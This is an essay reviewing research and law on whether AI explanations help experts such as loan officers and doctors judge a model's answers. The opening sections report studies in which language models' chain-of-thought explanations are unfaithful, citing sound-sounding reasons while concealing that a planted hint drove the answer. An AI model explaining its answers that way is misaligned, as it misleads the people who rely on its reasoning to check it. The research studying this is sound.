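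The bank's model suggests a more innocent explanation. Suppose an applicant's debt and missed payments each add 35 points, and nothing else changes. The risk is 95%, and removing either factor still leaves it at 60%, well above the limit of 50%. The removal test would count neither factor as a cause of the refusal, although an explanation that cited both would be faithful. An answer supported by plenty of evidence stays the same when any one piece is removed, and correct answers probably have more evidence behind them. Bolla and colleagues say that their test measures only how sensitive the output is, and Afolabi and colleagues note that removing one step at a time misses the combined effect of several.

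The hint test doesn't have this weakness. Because the researchers add the hint themselves, they know what changed the answer and can check whether the explanation mentions it. The test is therefore better evidence that these explanations can be unfaithful, though patients' notes rarely contain a hint that names the answer outright.

Unfaithful explanations do more harm if readers find them convincing. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, asked 300 lay people how sure they were that ten health statements were true or false. They then saw an AI's verdict on each statement, which was wrong for half of them, and rated the statements again. One group saw only the verdict. A second also saw a poor explanation, which was vague, irrelevant or in support of the opposite conclusion. A third saw the verdict with a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT.

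On average across the ten statements, 58% of people moved towards the AI's verdict when it came alone, 60% when it came with a poor explanation and 69% when it came with a plausible one. The poor explanations, which most resemble the empty reason given at the photocopier, added almost nothing to the effect of the bare verdict. The AI was wrong about five of the statements, and the majority had been right about three of those before seeing its verdict. The majority switched to the wrong answer on all three when the verdict came with a plausible explanation, on one when it came with a poor explanation, and on none when it came alone.

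In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) studied confidence by asking 124 online participants to read three short news extracts each, label them as left, centre or right, and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants then saw a label from GPT-4o with either a one-sentence or a three-point explanation, and could change their answers. The reference labels were based on each publisher's usual political leaning, a convention that can be wrong about a particular article. Two trained annotators agreed with these labels on 90% and 82% of the articles.

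| | AI matched the reference label | AI differed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in confidence | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Participants matching the reference label, before the AI's help | 68% | 26% |
| Participants matching the reference label, after it | 76% | 18% |

The gains and losses cancelled out, so participants matched the reference labels on 47% of the extracts both before and after seeing the explanations, but they ended up more confident. Those who saw the longer explanations changed their label in 37 of 186 cases, compared with 14 of 186 for those who saw the shorter ones, though their confidence rose no more than the other group's.

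These results fit Nguyen's account, but they don't show that the explanations caused the extra confidence. Nobody in the study saw a label without an explanation, so the label alone could have raised confidence. Reading the extract a second time could also have raised it. Sergeeva and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became more confident after receiving advice whether or not they took it.

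### Should users see the reasoning at all?

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should stop offering chain-of-thought text to users as an explanation. They do not object to models using such text internally, where it can improve accuracy. They base their argument on existing research and report no new experiment.

The wording of an explanation can make a model seem to be thinking, as when it writes "I initially assume X" and then revises the assumption. People don't defer to a system just because it seems to think, any more than they would ask just anyone to calculate a dose. But if it also seems to know more than they do, its reasons may replace their own weighing of the evidence, when they should only add to it. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which some participants saw an AI explanation that contradicted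 known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Users may not even see the model's full reasoning, because some products show only a summary written by a smaller model or a label such as "analysing".

Lack and colleagues don't think that making chain-of-thought text faithful would be enough. A faithful account of how a model reached a wrong answer may still persuade people to accept it, and medical judgement also draws on much that the model hasn't seen. They would rather treat an AI tool like a drug. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials show that patients get better. Doctors could likewise rely on good clinical studies of an AI tool and on knowing which kinds of case it tends to get wrong. Lack and colleagues would change their minds if chain-of-thought text proved faithful and useful, and helped people reject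 incorrect answers.

That last condition is good because an experiment can test it. The recommendation to withhold the text is less well supported. Some of the clinical evidence for it comes from older kinds of explanation, such as heat maps. Withholding the reasons also doesn't stop people from deferring to the machine, since more than half of the people in the health study moved towards a verdict that came without reasons.

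### What can be said for clarity

One reply is that clarity often accompanies truth. Nguyen himself cites an analysis by Reber and Unkelbach, who concluded that ease of understanding is a good guide to truth wherever people meet more true statements than false ones. The neuroscience experiment partly supports this, since even the novices found good explanations more satisfying than bad ones, with or without the brain scans.

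But an expert looking for an AI's mistakes also needs explanations to feel clear less often when the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and its explanations feel clear in 81 of those and in 9 of the 10 cases where it is wrong. Of the 90 clear explanations, 9 come with a wrong answer. That is 10%, the same error rate the officer started with, so clarity is no help in finding the mistakes. If only 3 of the 10 wrong answers had felt clear, the error rate among the clear ones would be 3 in 84, or under 4%, and a confusing explanation would be a useful warning.

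Clarity can help people spot wrong answers only if those answers feel less clear than right ones. In the news study, confidence rose equally for right and wrong answers. Afolabi and colleagues also asked ten lay people and five doctors to rate the models' answers to 30 patients' questions. Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when doctors rated them as more accurate and complete. With Gemini, lay people tended to trust answers more when doctors rated them as more accurate. These are small samples, but the results give little reason to count on clarity as a sign of accuracy.

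Another reply is that experts are harder to fool. The neuroscientists in Weisberg's study were, and Lack and colleagues cite dermatology experiments in which experienced physicians resisted wrong AI advice better than lay people did. The students were still swayed after a term's teaching, which suggests that a little training isn't enough. The neuroscientists were also judging claims about their own subject. A doctor can likewise recognise bad medicine in an AI's explanation, but medical knowledge won't reveal that the model took its answer from a hint and gave sound medical reasons for it. So the evidence supports this reply when an explanation contains an error the expert knows enough to recognise, but not when it is plausible but unfaithful.

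The last reply is that nobody can check an unclear explanation. An officer can object to "savings, plus four" only because the interface states it plainly. This is a good argument against making explanations deliberately obscure, which neither Nguyen nor Trout recommends. The work on explanatory depth gives the reply some indirect support, since people found the gaps in their knowledge once they had to put each step into words.

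But people who can check an explanation may not act on what they find. In the health study, 42% of those who saw the poor explanations complained about the quality of the advice, yet the group as a whole still moved towards the AI's verdict as often as people who saw no explanation.

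## The case against explaining individual predictions after the fact

A convincing explanation can accompany a wrong answer, and an expert can't tell by reading it whether it reflects how the model reached that answer. Some critics conclude that after-the-fact explanations of single predictions cannot do what designers intend. Some of them would instead test the whole system thoroughly and let experts rely on the results, as doctors rely on drug trials. Others would replace the model with one that experts can read.

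### What a heat map leaves out

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued for testing models. They discuss a heat map laid over a chest X-ray that a model has labelled as pneumonia. The strongest colour covers part of one lung. A radiologist may see cloudy tissue there, a sign of pneumonia, and assume that the model responded to it. But the same patch can also contain the edge of the heart, a blood vessel or a texture from the scanner. The map shows which area influenced the prediction but not which feature in that area, so the radiologist has to guess. Ghassemi and colleagues think people tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have used themselves.

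*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) compares two heat maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky. One showed the evidence that the picture was of a husky, and the other showed the evidence that it was of a transverse flute. The two maps looked essentially the same. Developers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers seldom see the similarity.

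HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a related argument by Babic and colleagues, who say that after-the-fact reasons give people "ersatz understanding".

### Testing a model like a drug

Ghassemi and colleagues recommend validating a model on cases it hasn't seen, both from the hospital that supplied its training data and from other hospitals. They advise against requiring explanations for clinical use. They still consider explanation methods useful when developers or auditors look for patterns across many cases.

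The philosopher Alex John London (2019) had already defended this kind of reliance in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors are justified in prescribing these drugs because there is evidence that they help. London adds that medical theories about causes are often shaky, so a treatment with a plausible explanation may still fail. He therefore thinks that giving up accuracy for explanations could harm patients. Lack and colleagues made the same comparison with drugs when they argued for withholding chain-of-thought text.

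Comparing AI to drugs sets a higher standard than many accuracy tests meet. In a drug trial, people take the drug and researchers count how many get better. An accuracy test typically runs the model on stored cases with no doctor involved, so it can't show what doctors will do with the model's answers. The proper equivalent of a drug trial would compare the decisions of doctors who have the AI with those of doctors who don't.

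A model also differs from a pill, whose chemistry is the same in every hospital, because it may have learned something peculiar to one hospital. Rudin cites a study by Zech and colleagues in which a neural network picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which describes the equipment and not the lungs. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word could help predict disease in one hospital and mislead in another. Testing the model at other hospitals could reveal the loss of accuracy, but not the reason for it. Rudin thinks a readable model would have exposed the problem, and concedes that even an after-the-fact explanation would have done so. That fits the role Ghassemi and colleagues allow for explanations, helping developers find faults.

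The harder problem for the validation argument is that an expert decides one case at a time. Suppose nine tenths of patients resemble a model's training data, and the model is right for 95% of them but only 45% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but that figure is badly misleading for a doctor whose patient doesn't resemble the training data.

Reporting accuracy separately for each group helps. Drug labels similarly warn against use in pregnancy or kidney disease, and these warnings can rest on observed harm without a theory of the mechanism. But somebody has to think of the group and find enough cases to test it. Many exceptions don't belong to such a group. For example, the bank may have mistyped an applicant's income, or the loan officer may know that an applicant is about to inherit a house. A confidence score doesn't solve this either. If the model is right in 80% of the cases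 where it reports 80% confidence, that is still an average, and it doesn't account for facts missing from the file.

Banks can check a model's predictions only against loans they made, so a model could do well in testing and still be wrong about many of the applicants it would turn away.

### A score that fits on a card

Rudin argues that any after-the-fact explanation of a model too complicated to read must be wrong in some cases. If the explanation always matched the model, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misleads readers in the other 10% of cases, and they don't know which cases those are.

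An explanation can even match a model's predictions while misdescribing how the model reaches them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simpler model that approximated COMPAS's scores using race, among other things, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that this doesn't follow, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an approximation can use race to reproduce scores calculated without it. This does not show that COMPAS is fair, and outsiders can't inspect the formula because it is a trade secret.

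With a readable model, the explanation is the calculation itself. One form is a points-based score, which doctors have long used for judging risks. Rudin reproduces one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years:

| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | +1 |
| A longer record of prior arrests | +1 more |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
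| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Take someone released at 22 with two prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance. They get one point for the two arrests, one for the ordinance and one for their age. The total is 3, which means a risk of 88.1%. Someone with the same record released at 30 would score 2, for a risk of 73.1%, and at 45 they would score 1, for a risk of 50%. The percentages follow a simple formula:

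risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by e, or about 2.7. The odds are even at a score of 1, about 2.7 to 1 at a score of 2 and about 7.4 to 1 at a score of 3.

An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose both the facts and the points on the scorecard, although the result looks like something a committee might have written. The algorithm searches for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that fit past cases as closely as possible. It subtracts a penalty for every fact it uses, so it includes a fact only if that improves the fit by more than the penalty. The search is difficult, and people do it badly by hand. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding items for a medical score before turning to the algorithm.

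A judge who reads this card can see that it omits the seriousness of the current crime, and can weigh that seriousness separately. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves it out too, but many judges may not know. Mistakes are also easier to find on the card. If the ordinance arrest belonged to somebody else, the 22-year-old could point this out. With only one prior arrest left, they would lose the point for having two as well as the point for the ordinance, and anyone could work out that the risk should be 50%. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information, so if 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of its forms will have at least one.

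In the refused loan example, the list of points on the officer's screen is an after-the-fact explanation, so it may not be faithful to how the model reached its decision. If the bank used a scorecard instead, the list would be the model, and anyone could question an entry such as "savings, plus four" before the card was used to score applicants.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin considers the trade-off between a model's readability and its accuracy largely a myth where the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, as they do for most loans. But many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate, and Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, repeats the concern that demands for transparency could push developers towards models that diagnose less well.

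A list of three rules predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked contestants to build an unreadable model of loan defaults and then explain it. Readable models predicted just as well, and one that Rudin helped build won a prize.

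Rudin suggests that such results occur because a limited set of data usually allows many models that are almost equally accurate, and the more there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Rudin therefore proposes barring companies from using an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one is available. A weaker version would only require them to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

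Images and text are much harder. A single pixel, unlike a person's age in a points score, means nothing by itself. For images, Rudin points to a network designed by Chen, Li and colleagues that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, it matches the bird's head, throat and feathers with typical examples and adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from.

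Those similarities are faithful, because the network uses them to reach its answer. But the network also learned its own measure of similarity, so someone looking at two matching throats still has to guess whether the colour, the markings or the lighting made them match. This is a smaller version of the problem with heat maps. Rudin offers no comparable design for a language model that reads a whole medical record or loan file, so an expert using such a model can't yet replace it with a readable one that works about as well.

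### House prices with the model in plain view

Rudin's case also assumes that people who can read a model will use it better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 lay people. Participants estimated the prices of flats with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each figure describing a flat by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

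The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups of about 250. One group had no model. The other four saw a model that used either two facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, with its weights either shown or hidden. These four groups all saw the same flats, the same eight facts about each and the same predictions, so any difference between them came from how the model was presented.

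After practising on ten flats, participants judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two flats were odd, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model with its weights hidden, even though the model was more accurate than the participants. People who could see the weights were also less likely to correct the model's mistakes on the two unusual flats.

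The other experiments looked for the reason:

| Change from the first experiment | Correcting the model's large mistakes |
|---|---|
| Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Seeing the weights again made people worse at it |
| People made their own estimate before seeing the model | People who saw the weights did better than in the first two experiments |
| Some people saw a note pointing out that the flat was unusual | The disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared with the note, but remained without it |

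The most likely explanation is that people were busy with the weights and failed to notice that the flat was strange. An officer could make the same mistake by checking that a scorecard adds up without looking at the applicant. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following it and estimating prices.

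The participants in these experiments were lay people who used an unfamiliar model for a short time. A credit officer who has used the same scorecard for years may have attention to spare. The experiments also don't test whether a readable model helps people who inspect it before anyone uses it, which may be its greatest advantage. But they give reason not to assume that an expert who can read a model will notice when it is wrong about a particular case.

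### Reasons owed to the person affected

People affected by a decision may be entitled to reasons whether or not explanations help experts. Someone refused a loan by a very accurate model may still want to correct a wrong figure, argue their case or know what to change before applying again. Validation alone doesn't give them the information they need to do this.

European law recognises this claim. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good, and the firm said only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what she was entitled to under the EU's General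 Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

The Court ruled that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the system's complexity is no excuse for withholding it. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data were used and how. If a company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the secrets to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

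Under the judgment, it could be enough to say how much the result would have changed with different data. For the refused loan, the bank might write: "We used your debts, missed payments, time in your job and savings. We would have approved the loan if your debts had been 30% of your income, or if you had missed no payments. More time in your job would not have been enough."

The words "actually applied" also suggest that an explanation must be faithful, which Rudin complained in 2018 was unclear under EU law. After this judgment, a plausible letter that left out the debt would be hard to defend. It would be much easier to prove such a letter unfaithful with a scorecard than with a model that nobody can read.

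This right under the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Ankolekar points out that having a doctor make the final decision, which is meant to protect patients, can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. The Court had narrowed this gap for credit in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment by treating a credit score as itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

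The EU AI Act's *Article 86* goes further, because it also applies when a person makes the decision based on an AI's output. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank, for example, would have to say that its model had recommended refusal, that an officer had reviewed the file, and what the main grounds were, including any that the model did not use. Many patients will not be able to rely on Article 86, because AI in medical devices generally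 counts as high-risk under a different annex.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, including loan applications, as Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the delay law in July 2026. It did not change Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so Article 86 probably has little effect before then. Private companies' systems already in use by that date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

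Neither law defines what makes an explanation meaningful. According to EU Law Radar, the Court of Justice has already been asked whether Article 86 is satisfied if an expert has checked the AI's result using their own professional skill. If the Court says yes, the expert's review could take the place of reasons. The applicant might get a better decision, but would still not know what to dispute.

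Likewise, an explanation can help the applicant without helping the officer. An applicant who is told "We would have approved the loan if you had missed no payments" can check that reason against their bank statements, but the officer cannot learn from it whether the model has misjudged this applicant. A warning that the model often overestimates the risk for people who have recently changed jobs would be far more useful to the officer, and the interface could show it without giving any reasons for the 68%.

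## The case for helping experts test the answer themselves

A warning about a model's known weaknesses gives a credit officer something to look into, which an account of how the model arrived at 68% may not. Some researchers therefore judge an explanation by whether it helps the expert check the AI's answer. Others would leave the answer out and have the tool supply evidence for and against whatever the expert proposes.

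### A path through a maze

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. The paper gives the example of an AI that claims there is a way through a maze. People who see only the claim can trust it, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the path, they can check whether it crosses a wall. This is quicker than solving a large maze, which can mean exploring many dead ends.

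Even a path lets the reader check only some things. A path that runs through a wall is clearly wrong, but there may still be another way out. A path to one exit isn't enough to check which of three exits is nearest, because the reader would also need to see the shortest paths to the other two.

The list of points for the refused loan gives the officer much less to check. The officer can confirm that the points add up to 68 and that the debt figure matches the applicant's bank statement, which may catch a typing error. But neither check shows whether this applicant would default. That depends partly on things nobody knows yet, such as whether the applicant will fall ill, so one person may repay while another with an identical file does not. The list describes how the model reached its prediction, and the prediction can be wrong even when the reasons look sensible.

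The same kind of explanation can work for one question and fail for another. Fok and Weld compare two uses of highlighted text. In one, an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence giving his birthplace in a trusted source, which settles the question. In the other, an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. The highlights look convincing, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, and readers have to read the whole review to find that out.

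On this view, an explanation of a single decision doesn't have to be faithful to how the AI reached it. A valid path through the maze proves that there is a way out, even if the AI found the exit by other means and drew the path afterwards. A list of a large model's weights would be faithful, but it wouldn't show whether the decision was right. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations have other uses, such as helping people learn over time what a model is good at.

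If people can always recognise a right answer, even a poor AI is useful to them. They accept its answer when it is right and work the problem out themselves when it isn't:

accuracy together = AI's accuracy + (1 − AI's accuracy) × person's accuracy alone

Someone who gets 80% right alone would reach 82% with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, and 94% with one that is right 70% of the time.

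Fok and Weld also sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In all five where it did, people and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, which include one on lending, only three showed this benefit, and in those three it also appeared when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld could see the results when they sorted the studies, which may have influenced the sorting. The five successes also came from mazes, trivia and questions about texts, where people can trace or look up the answer, while credit risk has no such answer at the time of the decision.

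### When checking is worth the effort

A checkable explanation does nothing for someone who doesn't check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice, though not always a conscious one. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to lose from a mistake. In its simplest form, checking pays if:

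cost of checking < chance that the AI is wrong × cost of a mistake

Suppose the AI is wrong in 20% of cases and each mistake takes an hour to put right. A check that catches every mistake is worth up to 12 minutes per case. If the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, the check is worth little more than a minute, so people have less reason to check a better AI. Their reason to check also depends on who is harmed by a mistake. A credit officer uses their own time to check, while much of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the applicant.

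Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why so many experiments have found no benefit from explanations. In those experiments, checking the explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task. Someone who has to estimate the calories on a plate, for example, saves little work by estimating them for each ingredient on a list.

Five studies with 731 people in total tested the idea. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in a pilot. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

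The first study used mazes of three sizes. On grids of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, people accepted wrong answers about as often with the path as without it. On a 50 by 50 grid, the path reduced overreliance and people got more answers right. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a benefit on the middle size too, so the task had to be harder than they thought for the explanation to help.

Other studies varied how hard the explanation was to check or how much participants were paid for correct answers. Some participants got written directions ("left, up, right"), which are harder to follow than a line on the maze. Overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when correct answers paid more. In the last study, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations for harder mazes and on explanations that were easier to understand.

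So people do respond to how much effort checking takes. But every wrong answer in the mazes came with a visible fault, an advantage explanations seldom have elsewhere. A wrong credit prediction may come with ordinary reasons, and making those easier to read would save the officer effort without exposing the mistake.

### Reading the evidence

For many questions, showing people the source material behind an answer is the best available way to help them check it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The screen showed the verdict, the AI's certainty and two boxes that opened to reveal the documents the AI had used. One group also got reasons for the verdict, a second got reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and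 a third got neither. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation did not reliably change these rates. They reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions and the explanations in 52%. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. The explanations apparently replaced some of the reading, but they did not measurably increase overreliance.

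Everyone in the study could open the documents, so the study doesn't show how much the documents improved decisions. It does suggest that people open sources more often when doing so takes slightly less effort. In earlier studies that supplied links to outside sources, 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. Here the documents opened on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both of them for every claim. In pilot tests, people focused on the documents so much that they neglected the AI, so Warren and colleagues changed the question and added a time limit to draw attention back to the AI.

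Evidence can mislead too. The researchers had left out the sources' names, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller, whose survey of how people explain things has guided many designers, now doubts that a decision tool should start with a recommendation. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster tells you what to do and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you have in mind, goes through the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you bring up. Miller thinks that most decision tools resemble Bluster and that this is a mistake. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, all but three chose Prudence, though this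 shows only a preference.

He calls his alternative evaluative AI. The tool may narrow down the options, but the expert chooses which ones to examine, and the tool then gives the evidence for and against each. In his example, a doctor examines a patch of abnormal skin that could be any of seven conditions. The tool highlights three as likely: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma and sees that the colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the patient's back count in favour of it. The uneven shape, itching and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then look at melanoma in the same way before making the diagnosis.

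An ordinary contrastive explanation doesn't let experts test the AI's answer themselves, because it only gives reasons for choosing that answer over some alternative. A doctor who doubts the answer can't learn from the explanation how two other diagnoses compare, or what counts against the AI's choice.

Miller's proposal is based on research into how experts think. People with experience tend to have a good idea early on and then test it. In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Those who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it did best. A tool that responds to the expert's own idea would support this habit, but one that opens with a recommendation may fix the expert's attention on that answer.

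Miller recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions that the expert has time to explore. This would exclude an officer with forty applications to get through. He also admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than accepting or rejecting one.

### How much a piece of evidence counts

A tool of this kind needs some way to calculate how strongly each fact supports a hypothesis. One method is the weight of evidence. For a piece of evidence e and a hypothesis h, it is:

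weight of evidence = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

P(e | h) is the probability of finding e if the hypothesis is true, and P(e | not h) is the probability of finding it if the hypothesis is false. The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 gives a positive weight, which supports the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which counts against it.

Suppose the doctor starts with odds of 1 to 3 (a 25% probability) that the patient has basal cell carcinoma. The likelihood ratios below are invented. The weights are base-2 logarithms, so each point doubles the odds.

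| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any findings | | | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Bleeds now and then | 4 | +2 | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| Scarring | 2 | +1 | 8 to 3 | 73% |
| Itching | 0.5 | −1 | 4 to 3 | 57% |

The weights add up to +2, which means that together the findings multiply the odds by four.

This addition is valid only if the findings are independent, both among patients who have the disease and among those who don't. If the scarring is a result of the bleeding, counting both overstates the evidence. Without the scarring, the odds end at 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. The result also depends on the starting odds. For a disease that starts at 1 to 99, the same three findings would raise the probability only to about 4%. An interface that shows the weights but not the starting odds could make a rare disease look likely.

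### Two experiments that disagree

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) used weights of evidence to test evaluative AI on 302 lay people. Participants read six facts about each of 12 houses and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third, the evaluative group, also saw no prediction but could see the evidence for and against all three price ranges. The AI was wrong about half the houses.

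| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for every price range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score measures accuracy and confidence together. It is the average squared difference between the probability people gave that their answer was right and the actual result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The evaluative group had the best score and took no longer than the other groups. Two of the groups didn't see the prediction, so for them "overreliance" and "underreliance" only measure whether their answers happened to match it.

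The improvement is smaller than it looks, because all three groups did worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored by saying "50%" for every answer. The balance of errors also depends on how accurate the AI is. Compared with the group that saw the prediction, the evaluative group accepted about 21 fewer of every 100 wrong predictions and rejected about 7 more of every 100 right ones. That means fewer errors overall when the AI is wrong half the time. If the rates stayed the same with an AI that was right in 90 of 100 cases, people would accept about two fewer wrong predictions and reject about six more right ones. The two effects cancel out when the AI is right about three quarters of the time.

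Le and colleagues also asked 95 other people to explain their choices. The evaluative group used the evidence more than other participants did, and often noticed when two price ranges were almost equally likely. But they had little protection against bad evidence. When the weights for one expensive house all favoured a medium price, every participant chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely it was that a person earned more than the median income. The average Brier score was 0.200 for people working alone, 0.173 for those who saw only the AI's recommendation and 0.230 for those who could ask for evidence on each side. The last group scored worst on average, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

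Participants in the evaluative group had to press one button to see the evidence in favour and another to see the evidence against. Of the 91 people in this group, 57 opened both sides every time. They usually pressed the second button within seconds of the first, which left little time for reading. When describing how they had decided, participants with no AI mentioned about three of the person's characteristics on average, while those in the evaluative group mentioned fewer than two.

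| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Three price ranges | Above or below the median |
| Facts about each case | 6 | 20 |
| Cases per person | 12 | 4 |
| AI's accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| Evidence | Some on screen from the start | Hidden until requested |
| Group with no AI | No | Yes |

Two of these differences, the number of possible answers and the accuracy of the AI, could explain much of the disagreement. With only two possible answers, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so users have no further options to explore and the tool offers little more than a feature attribution sorted into two columns. Any design that hides the AI's answer will also look good if the AI is wrong half the time. Kornowicz's participants had a more accurate AI, so hiding its recommendation may have deprived them of useful information.

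If the first explanation is right, evaluative AI is more useful to a doctor deciding which of several diseases a patient has than to a loan officer deciding whether to grant a loan. Neither experiment tested evaluative AI on experts, the people Miller had in mind.

### How clinicians check

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes an 18-month study of a Norwegian team building a tool that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers expected clinicians to want technical explanations, but the clinicians couldn't say what they needed when asked. The developers then watched three clinicians disagree about a video. One replayed a ten-second stretch until the others saw what had worried her.

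This gave the team the idea of a graph showing the AI's risk estimate for every five seconds of video. Clinicians could go straight to the parts with the highest estimates and watch them again. For one infant, the AI gave an overall risk of 8%, but the graph rose near the end of the video. The clinicians replayed that part, saw a clenched fist and decided it meant little without other signs.

In the most revealing case, the eighth of the trial's nine infants, the AI put the risk of cerebral palsy at 76%, but the clinicians had judged it low. The specialist's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, which did not go very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to watch the child more closely.

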